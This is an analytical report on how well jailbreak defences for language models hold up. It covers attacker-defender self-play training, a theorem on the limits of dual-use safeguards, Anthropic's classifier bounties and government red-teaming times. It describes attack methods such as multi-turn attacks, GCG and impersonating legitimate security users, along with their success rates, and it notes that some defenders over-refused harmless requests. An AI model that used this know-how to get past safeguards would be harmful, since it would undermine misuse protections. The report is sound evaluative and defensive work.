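Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evaluation Game* that protection from fine-tuning doesn't transfer far. In their game, an evaluator searches a model for jailbreaks and a trainer fine-tunes the model in response. In the simplest version, prompts lie on a circle and each fix protects the prompts within a certain distance. If this distance is below a critical threshold, the trainer keeps missing a constant share of the evaluator's prompts over a long series of rounds. On a circle of 1,000 prompts, a fix that protects one prompt and two neighbours on each side covers five prompts, so the trainer needs at least 200 fixes to protect them all.

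Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on adversarial prompts. All three refused new prompts more reliably the closer those prompts were to the fine-tuning data. They conclude that an audit can't distinguish a genuine fix from a memorised patch if it ignores how the trainer has adapted. A developer therefore shows very little by rerunning last month's jailbreaks and finding that they all fail. Self-play may transfer better than fine-tuning on a fixed set, because the attacker changes its prompts after each fix. The developer would still have to test the defender on prompts far from any that the attacker wrote.

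### When attackers can imitate legitimate users

Wu and colleagues' defender loses because it has too little capacity, but *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) derives a limit that holds even for a defender with unlimited computing power. The limit concerns dual-use tasks, in which any answer that helps a legitimate user could also help a malicious one. For example, an analysis of a software flaw can support an authorised security test or a break-in. The safeguard has to decide what to release before anyone uses the answer.

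Evidence about a user is copyable if an attacker can reproduce it. An attacker can send the same request as a legitimate user, claim the same purpose and give the same replies to follow-up questions. Suppose the developer can release four kinds of answer about a software flaw. The paper describes these four kinds, but the numbers here are invented.

| Answer released | Value to an authorised tester | Value to an intruder |
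|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on mitigation only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete working exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

The developer chooses a target *q* for the average value that legitimate users get. Let Γ(*q*) be the lowest average value to an intruder among all mixtures of answers that meet the target. Here Γ(0.7) is 0.3, which the developer achieves by always explaining the flaw. Γ(0.85) is 0.625, because the developer has to explain the flaw half the time and give the working exploit the other half.

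The proof that no safeguard can do better than Γ(*q*) has four steps:

1. The developer commits to a rule for releasing answers, which may include any number of questions to the user and any random choices.
2. The attacker behaves exactly as a legitimate user would, so the rule gives both of them each kind of answer equally often.
3. That mixture of answers gives legitimate users at least *q*, because the developer designed the rule to do so.
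4. By definition, every mixture that gives legitimate users at least *q* gives an intruder at least Γ(*q*).

The developer can also reach this floor exactly by ignoring the conversation and giving everyone the best mixture, so asking more questions or using better classifiers can't lower the worst case. If attackers copy legitimate users imperfectly, the floor falls by at most the statistical distance between the two groups' behaviour.

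As a result, a developer can have any two of useful capability, reliable safety and open access, but not all three. "Reliable safety" means a ceiling below Γ(*q*) on the help an attacker can get, and "open access" means that users need no credential that attackers can't copy. Refusing everything is safe and open but useless. Giving everyone the best mixture is useful and open, but attackers get Γ(*q*). To make the service useful and safe, the developer has to give up open access and require a credential that legitimate users hold more often than attackers do. The developer can allow for some attackers holding the credential too, but only if the ceiling is above zero.

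This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem. Their judge scores the text of the prompt and the response, so an explanation of a flaw gets the same score whoever asked for it. The defender can be at equilibrium, with no response that the judge counts as unsafe, and still give an intruder 0.3 each time. The paper also shows that the floors add up over repeated sessions, whether or not the sessions are independent. An attacker who splits a task into ten such requests therefore gets at least 3, if the values of the parts are additive.

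How much this matters depends on the size of the floor. The floor is above zero almost directly because of the dual-use condition, since if every useful answer helps an attacker a little, a useful service must too. The paper doesn't measure the floor for any real task, and its scale measures the help available in an answer, not the probability or severity of harm. The floor also doesn't apply where a developer is willing to refuse everyone. For requests that hardly any legitimate users make, such as detailed help with a pathogen, the developer can set *q* to zero with little effect on legitimate users. Cyber misuse is harder, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. The paper also cites a documented espionage campaign in which attackers copied legitimate users by falsely claiming to work for a legitimate security organisation.

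A credential helps to the extent that it predicts how people will use the answer. The paper gives a condition that any rule must meet to hold an attacker's help to a ceiling β:

β + *d* + η ≥ Γ(*q*).

Here *d* measures how differently the credential is distributed among legitimate and malicious uses, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap), and η measures how imperfectly attackers copy everything else. In the example, suppose the developer wants to give testers 0.7 and intruders no more than 0.05, and attackers copy perfectly. Then *d* must be at least 0.25. Given equal numbers of legitimate and malicious uses, the best guess from the credential alone about whether a use is malicious would have to be right at least 62.5% of the time. A *d* of 0.25 may not be enough, and stolen credentials and dishonest holders lower *d*. OpenAI's programme for trusted cyber users, which the paper cites,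 checks identity, account security and professional role. A developer relying on such a programme would need to estimate *d* for it, and training the model against an attacker gives no information about *d*.

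## How models trained in attacker-defender games fare against outside attackers

Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that if Self-RedTeam's players reached an equilibrium, the defender would respond safely to every prompt, including prompts from attackers that took no part in training. A single response that the training judge scores as unsafe therefore shows that training ended short of an equilibrium. The theorem would still be true, but a developer could no longer cite it for that model. *MAGIC*'s theorem has the same implication. AdvGame's equilibrium doesn't guarantee a safe defender, so unsafe responses there don't show whether the players reached it.

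### Inside and outside the training game

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each run took a few hours on four GPUs and stopped after 200 training steps, by which point nearly all of the defender's responses inside the game were harmless. They also tested the models on WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests. After training, the share of these requests that got a harmful response fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 74.2% to 37.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 67.5% to 21.4% for the ordinary Llama model.

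The test prompts were close to the training material because the game's seeds were plain requests from the same collection. The 7-billion-parameter defender learned to handle almost every disguise its own attacker produced, but it still failed on about half of those from an outside attacker.

Liu and colleagues ran these tests with random sampling switched off, so the defender should give the same response each time it sees the same prompt. An attacker who finds one failing prompt can therefore send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1, the lowest in the theorem's game. That game's value is at least 0, so this defender's exploitability is at least 1. The classifier that scored WildJailbreak was also the judge in training, so a change of standard can't explain the failures.

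### Three systems with a separate attacker

Three later groups gave the attacker its own network. The *MAGIC* team, led from Shanghai AI Laboratory, first fine-tuned its attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because it had found that ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. The team then trained the attacker and defender in turns. Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained both AdvGame models simultaneously for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs.

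In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains an attacker and a defender with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They train the attacker alone first, then update the two models alternately, ten steps at a time. They find that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, which leaves the defender with little to learn from.

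All four groups trained a defender from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The table gives the share of these requests that got a harmful response.

| System | Judge in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| *MAGIC* | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% |
| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 8.5% |
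| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 21.2% |

Every system improved the model a great deal. But the four figures in the third column differ by up to 17 percentage points, even though they all describe the same untrained model on the same benchmark. The difference must come from the judges and test settings, so the last column doesn't give a reliable ranking. Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because they copy their figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge.

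The choice of judge can also affect results more after training than before it. On unrevised requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the classifier that *MAGIC* used as its training judge rated 25.0% of responses harmful before training and 1.9% after. In a second test on unrevised HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as judge, the rates were 25.6% and 13.4%. The two tests therefore gave similar rates for the original model but differed sevenfold for the trained one. Self-RedTeam's model shows a similar gap, 4.7% with *MAGIC*'s classifier and 19.4% with GPT-4o, even though it was trained with a different classifier as judge. The second test also used different software, so the cause of these gaps is uncertain. One possible explanation is that game training teaches models to give responses that safety classifiers accept but a more general judge doesn't.

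Results also vary between runs of the same training method. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated theirs with three random seeds and got an average failure rate of 21.8% on WildJailbreak, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When they skipped the attacker's head start, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. A single reported run could be a lucky one, so a reviewer needs test results for the released model itself and can't rely on results for the method.

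### What the game adds to ordinary safety training

Three of the four groups also trained defenders without an adapting attacker, which helps separate the effect of the game from that of extra safety training. In Liu and colleagues' simplest comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model failed on 59.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on a fixed set of attacks and on 31.8% after self-play.

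Both of those models became much worse at ordinary conversation. Judges had preferred the original model's answers to those of a stronger model 33.4% of the time, but this fell to 22.9% for the defender trained alone and 20.7% for the self-play one. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in training on ordinary helpful responses, which restored the conversation scores but narrowed the gap in safety. The failure rates became 56.6% for the defender trained alone and 48.9% for the self-play one. On HarmBench's disguised requests the two were nearly equal, at 15.9% and 16.1%. The game's advantage was larger for the 14-billion-parameter model, where they report an average improvement of 17% over the defender trained alone.

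In *MAGIC*, the main benefit of the game is fewer needless refusals. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, without an attacker, failed on 12.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it complied with only 49.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 96.8% for the full method. The defender trained without an attacker had moved towards refusing everything, which scores well on any test that counts only harmful responses. Low attack success is therefore weak evidence about a general assistant unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. AdvGame's Llama model shows the same trade-off, with compliance on such requests falling from 98.8% to 69.9%.

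Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time, with the following effects on the Qwen model's failure rate on WildJailbreak.

| Version of AdvGame | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each response alone instead of comparing two | 30.8% |
| Current models generate the training examples, instead of a running average of past versions | 49.5% |

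Removing AdvGame's adaptive attacker, the part that the game theory describes, roughly doubled the failures. Two engineering choices, the judge used for scoring and the averaging used for stability, mattered more. A reviewer who attributes AdvGame's good results to its game structure would therefore overstate what the theory contributed.

A stronger attacker seems to produce a stronger defender. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, the defender failed on 31.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and on 21.2% after training against one twice that size. Similarly, in smaller experiments before their main run, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its prompts on the defender first.

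### Attackers that adapt to the finished model

WildJailbreak is a fixed list, so it can't adapt to a defender's weaknesses. Three of the groups also ran automated attackers, which search for a prompt that works on the particular model they are attacking. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN produce readable text. GCG needs access to the model's weights and produces unreadable text. X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

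| Attack | Self-RedTeam | *MAGIC* | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP | Not reported | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% → 33.6% | 47.8% → 24.4% | Not reported |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Not reported | 75.0% → 54.7% | Not reported |
| GCG | Not reported | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% → 80.0% | 94.9% → 85.4% | Not reported |

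Training lowered every attack success rate in the table, but none reached zero. AdvGame did best against attacks that use readable text, which Paulus and colleagues say was their focus. They deliberately left out unreadable attacks such as GCG, which still succeeded on a quarter of requests. This weakness matters most to a developer who publishes the model's weights.

Attacks over several turns remained the most successful. One of them, X-Teaming, succeeded 62% of the time against Self-RedTeam's smallest Qwen model and 66% against its largest. *MAGIC*'s figures give a better idea of how much effort an attack takes. After training, 43.0% of individual attempts worked, and at least one of ten attempts worked for 85.4% of requests. If every request had been equally hard and every attempt independent, ten attempts would have broken 99.6% of requests, so some requests must be much harder than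 others. All ten attempts failed on about one request in seven, and about half of the attempts on the rest worked.

These two groups of requests are very different for the uplift model, which needs the time spent per answered request. The requests the defender answered would delay a novice with the same tools by only a few attempts each. The defender might keep refusing the others for a long time, or might answer them on the eleventh attempt. If the refused requests covered an essential stage of a weapons project, the defender would be more useful than its 85.4% failure rate suggests. HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful requests, so it can't show whether this is true for any particular threat.

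These results strengthen the doubt about whether levelling-off shows equilibrium. *MAGIC* used requests from HarmBench to show that its game had stabilised, but on requests from the same benchmark, the outside attackers' single-turn attacks succeeded against the trained model between 11% and 55% of the time. The game's own attacker had stopped improving even though many attacks could still succeed.

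AdvGame's defender was still vulnerable to the attacker from its own game. Paulus and colleagues had that attacker write ten prompts for each HarmBench request, and at least one worked on 11.3% of requests, compared with 55.6% against the original model. The attacker used no search and got no feedback between prompts, so a patient user of the same attacker could presumably do better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated their defenders on fixed benchmarks, without an attacker that adapts to the finished model. This is a large omission because the defenders in their main results had trained only against single-turn attacks, and in separate tests their multi-turn attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had never trained on. They also report that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during training, and that two techniques for preventing this didn't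 fix it. They think this may explain why the defender did badly on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Even after training against the larger attacker, the defender failed on 24.0% of DAN prompts, compared with 1.7% of prompts from another benchmark. A defender's score on attacks like those it trained against is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

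### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues' attacker, GPT-Red, differs from these systems mainly in scale. It started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and Wallace and colleagues call its training the largest published safety run of its kind. They trained it against many defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests it was learning each one's weaknesses.

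Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and then added its attacks to GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was not a player in the game, so an equilibrium theorem about GPT-Red and its opponents would not cover the model that OpenAI released. The researchers also don't claim to have reached an equilibrium. In their smaller experiments, the attacker kept finding new strategies as the defender learned to resist the old ones.

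They tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

- GPT-Red attacked the model afresh, in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that it hadn't trained on. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each recent model.
- They divided GPT-Red's earlier attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets, and the whole area of coding agents. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests.
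- They replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, once they had corrected one grading error.
- They replayed a class of attacks that an earlier training run had specialised in. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The figure of under 4% is an average across attempts. If each attempt succeeded 4% of the time and attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about a third of the time. Each attempt includes many trial messages to the defender, so this attacker has a large advantage over most people. Wallace and colleagues also note that the test leaves out the protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which makes attack success look higher than it would be in practice.

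The second test shows how much the result depends on the choice of attacks. When tested on the strongest attacks or on an unfamiliar area, the model still failed between 11% and nearly 50% of the time. Training on the weaker half of the attacks and testing on the stronger half is demanding, which makes the result more useful to a reviewer than one from a random split. Some of the failures may be errors in the test, since Wallace and colleagues say that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes stop any model from reaching 100%. Such errors make it hard to check a prediction of no failures at all.

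The most important limitation for a misuse safety case is that all of these results concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues built training tasks in which the attacker tries to get harmful help, including help with weapons, and a judge scores each response by how close it comes to the most harmful possible answer. They reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate or reformat it, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. But they publish no results on how well GPT-5.6 refuses harmful requests under attack, and they write that GPT-Red has had less training on such jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. These areas matter most for misuse, and the smaller systems did worst against attacks over several turns. The paper shows that self-play can run at production scale and that robustness to one kind of attack can improve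 quickly. It is not yet known whether the same effort would improve refusals as much.

### Retests by other groups

Most of the tests described so far were run by the groups that built the defenders, and a group's own attackers may be weaker than those its defender will meet later. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built stronger attackers that adapted to each published defence they tested. These attackers got past most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Wallace and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both cite the study as a reason to train against attackers that learn. The study appeared in October 2025, before AdvGame, *MAGIC*, AdvGRPO and GPT-Red, so it doesn't show how those systems would have done. It suggests, though, that a reviewer should treat a low attack success rate from the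 developer's own attackers as provisional.

Self-RedTeam is the only game-trained system here that other groups have retested in detail. Two groups with competing methods downloaded its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and attacked it with PAIR, which Liu and colleagues had also used.

| Who ran PAIR | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
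| The *MAGIC* team | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

Self-RedTeam still lowered attack success rates in both rival groups' tests, but the effect was smaller than first reported. Both groups also recorded higher success rates against the original model, so some of the difference comes from their judges and settings. Those can't explain all of it, because the relative reduction also shrank. Both groups were presenting a competing method and had a reason to prefer a weak result for Self-RedTeam, but they used the released model and a standard attack, which limits how far they could bias the comparison.

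The multi-turn result was also weaker in *MAGIC*'s test. Self-RedTeam lowered the share of requests that X-Teaming broke from 94.9% to 89.9%, and the share of individual attempts that worked from 50.7% to 50.4%. For an attacker who needs just one success per request, the trained model was barely harder to misuse than the original.

None of these retests directly measured an equilibrium claim, and no independent group appears to have published a test that does. Such a test would train a new attacker against the frozen defender and score the result with the game's own payoffs. In the closest published result, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 40.9% of requests against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model, with ten prompts per request. That attacker had trained against a different opponent, so 40.9% is likely to understate what an attacker trained against this model could achieve.

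The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red never trained against it. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a single fixed defender, the attackers did better against that defender but worse against other models. An attacker trained only against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably have a higher success rate than GPT-Red's 4%.

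## What expert red-teaming and bug bounties show in comparison

Developers and governments also pay people to attack models. A successful attack by one of these testers shows that the safeguards can fail, as does one by a trained attacker. Repeated failed attacks are harder to interpret, because their significance depends on how many people tried, how long they spent, what they stood to gain and what counted as success. Anthropic has published these details for several rounds of testing.

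### Anthropic's first classifier bounty

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty that tested a prototype. Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, and invited 405 people from 800 applications, which a language model had scored for the applicants' effort, skill and ethics. The paper counts 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

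Anthropic explained the system's design to the participants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions revealed nothing dangerous. A jailbreak that got all ten answered would earn up to $15,000, and one that got fewer would earn less. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real misuser would get.

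Participants sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000. No report got all ten answers past the halfway mark, although nine got more than six past it. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report got more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest, so an average success rate is weak evidence of whether a project that depends on the hardest question would succeed.

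Sharma and colleagues also estimate that the classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude in a process with many steps. They assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with the best participant's six out of ten, and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers helped, the chance of getting ten in a row would be 0.6%. But this rough estimate assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which the results for the ten questions contradict. A determined person could also look for a missing step elsewhere.

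The absence of a universal jailbreak is less impressive than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so nobody would have released it. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the paper tested it with automated attacks rather than a new bounty. Second, one report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and didn't count it because the classifier had worked. In a safety case for the whole service, a reviewer could reasonably count it, because a misuser can exploit a failure in any component.

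### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported the outcome in a post on the demonstration.

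Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The effort behind the one universal jailbreak was about 3,700 hours if one counts only the 339 people who got at least one answer, or more than 10,000 hours if one counts all 13,960 users.

The demonstration made the attackers' task easier than it would be in a real product. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a misuser would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have watched for suspicious accounts and updated them. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26%.

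That one universal jailbreak was found here and none in the bounty doesn't establish that the prototype was stronger. Even at an average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty's participants would have had a 28% chance of finding none in the 4,720 hours that Sharma and colleagues estimate they spent.

### Four versions of the classifiers

Anthropic has continued its bug bounty. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. Under the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people Anthropic has accepted can report jailbreaks at any time and get free access to a model for testing.

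*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses bounties to compare four versions of the system, with top payouts of $25,000 to $35,000. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of the eight target answers past the same halfway mark. A universal jailbreak has to get all eight past it.

| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks from the bounty |
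|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a December 2025 trial. That is a much better trade-off than the prototype's, and it shows that a system can resist so much effort and still be usable.

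Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version (third row) in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty has also found no universal jailbreak for the production version (fourth row), but that version has faced only about a third as many queries. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than the two-stage version's bounty result, which proved misleading.

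The researchers rank the versions by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and the production version does best, but the counts are too small to support much of that ranking. If the production version had been as weak as the two-stage one, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. If it had been as weak as the version in the first row, they would have found that few about 12% of the time. The production version is probably better than the first, but there is little evidence that it is better than the two in between.

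### How long government experts need

The expert-time measurements mentioned earlier come from UK AISI's own red team. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. The 40-fold rise in expert time between two models was from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

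Jailbreak times also vary within a single generation of models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, an AISI red-teamer says the team needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Developers have concentrated their defenses on a subset of misuse requests, and jailbreaks for requests outside it can take only about ten minutes. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The article doesn't establish that this jailbreak was universal.

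The best attacker would need no more time than an expert, but a novice could need longer. In the uplift model's worked example, finding a universal jailbreak had to take at least 24 eight-hour days to keep the risk below the threshold. If an expert needs six hours, a novice would have to be at least 32 times slower and get no help from anyone who had already found the jailbreak. A developer could argue that novices are that much slower, but it would need evidence from novices, because expert times don't show how long novices take.

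### System cards and outside checks

Developers report many of their own test results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The AISI speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* warns that a model can look very robust in its system card while people online quickly post toxic output from it. The card may still be accurate about the requests the developer worked hardest to block. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers have described safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. This can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure by a common standard or better than a competitor's model.

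FAR.AI tried to supply that standard with the leaderboard described earlier, which ran the same attacks on models from four developers. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. For Grok, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber misuse alone. FAR.AI found none for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but says this is "not a certificate of safety". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explains that one reason is that the test left out attackers who adjust each attempt after seeing a refusal. He treats the test as a minimum that any released model should pass. For some models, letting an expert choose the attacks increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold.

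A developer's headline measure can also leave out failures that a government cares about. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. Anthropic's claim and the government's concern could both have been justified, since a count of universal jailbreaks would have stayed at zero despite this one.

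### What zero finds rules out

The earlier rule for a run of failed tries also works for hours of effort, if testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour and the hours are independent. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on λ is one per 1,000 hours.

The number of finds that such a limit still allows depends on how much effort the public will spend.

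| Hours without a find | Upper limit per 1,000 hours | Finds still possible in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,736 (production classifiers) | 1.7 | About 170 |
| 3,000 (Anthropic's headline figure for the first bounty) | 1.0 | 100 |
| 4,720 (best estimate for the same bounty) | 0.6 | About 63 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

These are the worst rates compatible with the results, and the true rates could be far lower. But 100,000 hours is a plausible figure for a popular product, since the public demonstration drew a tenth of that in a week. To bring the last column down to one, a developer would need 300,000 hours without a find, which would cost $6 million at the first bounty's average of about $20 an hour. A large developer could afford that but might struggle to recruit enough skilled people.

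In the uplift model, the implications of the limit depend on whether attackers share jailbreaks. At one find per 1,000 hours, a novice working eight hours a day for 60 days has a 38% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The search would take up so much of that time that the average novice's chance of success would be about 2%, compared with 4% with no assistant. But ten such novices would be likely to find several jailbreaks between them. If the first to find one passed it on, the others could use the assistant almost as if it had no safeguards, which in the example meant 0.6 extra successful attacks a year, three times the threshold. To prevent this, the developer would have to notice the jailbreak and block it before it spread.

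### Why hours of attack are not interchangeable

The 3/*T* rule assumes that every hour of red-teaming is equally likely to succeed, whoever does it and however long they have already spent. In the demonstration, all four complete passes came in the last two of the seven days, which would have a probability below 1% if each pass had been equally likely to come on any day. Participants were probably learning as they went, and the prizes announced on the third day may have attracted better ones. Either way, an early period without successes is poor evidence about what comes later.

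The total also doesn't show how long any one person kept trying. In the first bounty, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours for one later version and 100 for another. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours won't find it. Some participants surely spent far longer than the average, but the total doesn't show how many.

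Discovery times can mislead in the opposite direction because they cover only the people who succeeded. Four testers succeeded in an average of 27 hours, but most testers never did, so that average doesn't describe the typical tester. The uplift model needs both the share of attackers who succeed and their speed, since a small, fast group can account for most of the risk.

Attackers' efforts also overlap, because participants who begin with the same published jailbreaks repeat one another's failures. If only one hour in three tries anything new, 3,000 hours count as only 1,000, and the upper limit rises from one find per 1,000 hours to three per 1,000 hours. Some of the work doesn't test the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grader, with answers that matched its checklist but would have been less useful than an unprotected model's.

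Finally, the participants are not a random sample of attackers. Anthropic screened its first group for ethics and skill. They were probably more skilled than the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, so the limit is cautious for novices, but not for professional criminals, state agencies, or experts like those who broke the two-stage version.

The number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs, calibrated with 69 participants' own reports of their time. They give a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours and warn that people may have overstated their hours. Across that interval, the limit ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 finds per 1,000 hours. That range matters less than the doubts about independence, which nobody has quantified.

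### The case against bounties and red teams

An average of $20 an hour is low pay for skilled security work, and participants had no guarantee of being paid for failed attempts. A misuser with a budget near the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice could outbid Anthropic's first two top prizes of $15,000 and $25,000, though not the later $35,000. Someone who finds a jailbreak and has a better offer elsewhere has a reason not to report it, so people may have found jailbreaks even when a bounty receives no reports. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price is within a novice's reach, which partly addresses this problem.

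The payment rules influence what participants look for. In the first bounty, an answer earned its reward once it had half the detail of the unprotected model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three-quarters of the detail, cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and raised the rewards for universal attacks.

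These changes favor universal jailbreaks over partial ones, which is a serious limitation for some harms. Simon Willison wrote in February 2025 that he was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed concerning gaps. Anthropic reasons that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers to most of a long list of questions, which is plausible for long projects. For harms that need only a few answers, which Clymer and colleagues already find hard to handle, nine reports of jailbreaks that each got answers to more than six of ten questions would be a bad result. The first bounty also tested only a chatbot with preset questions, so it didn't cover tools or agents.

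Anthropic, the developer, controls most of the process that produces these numbers. It chose the questions, built the graders and decided which winning jailbreaks counted as universal. For the later comparisons, it also left out the queries of people whom the classifiers had refused no more than 5% of the time. Each choice has a sensible explanation, and Anthropic has published results unfavorable to itself, including the jailbreaks from outside experts. But a reviewer cannot recheck the counts without the logs.

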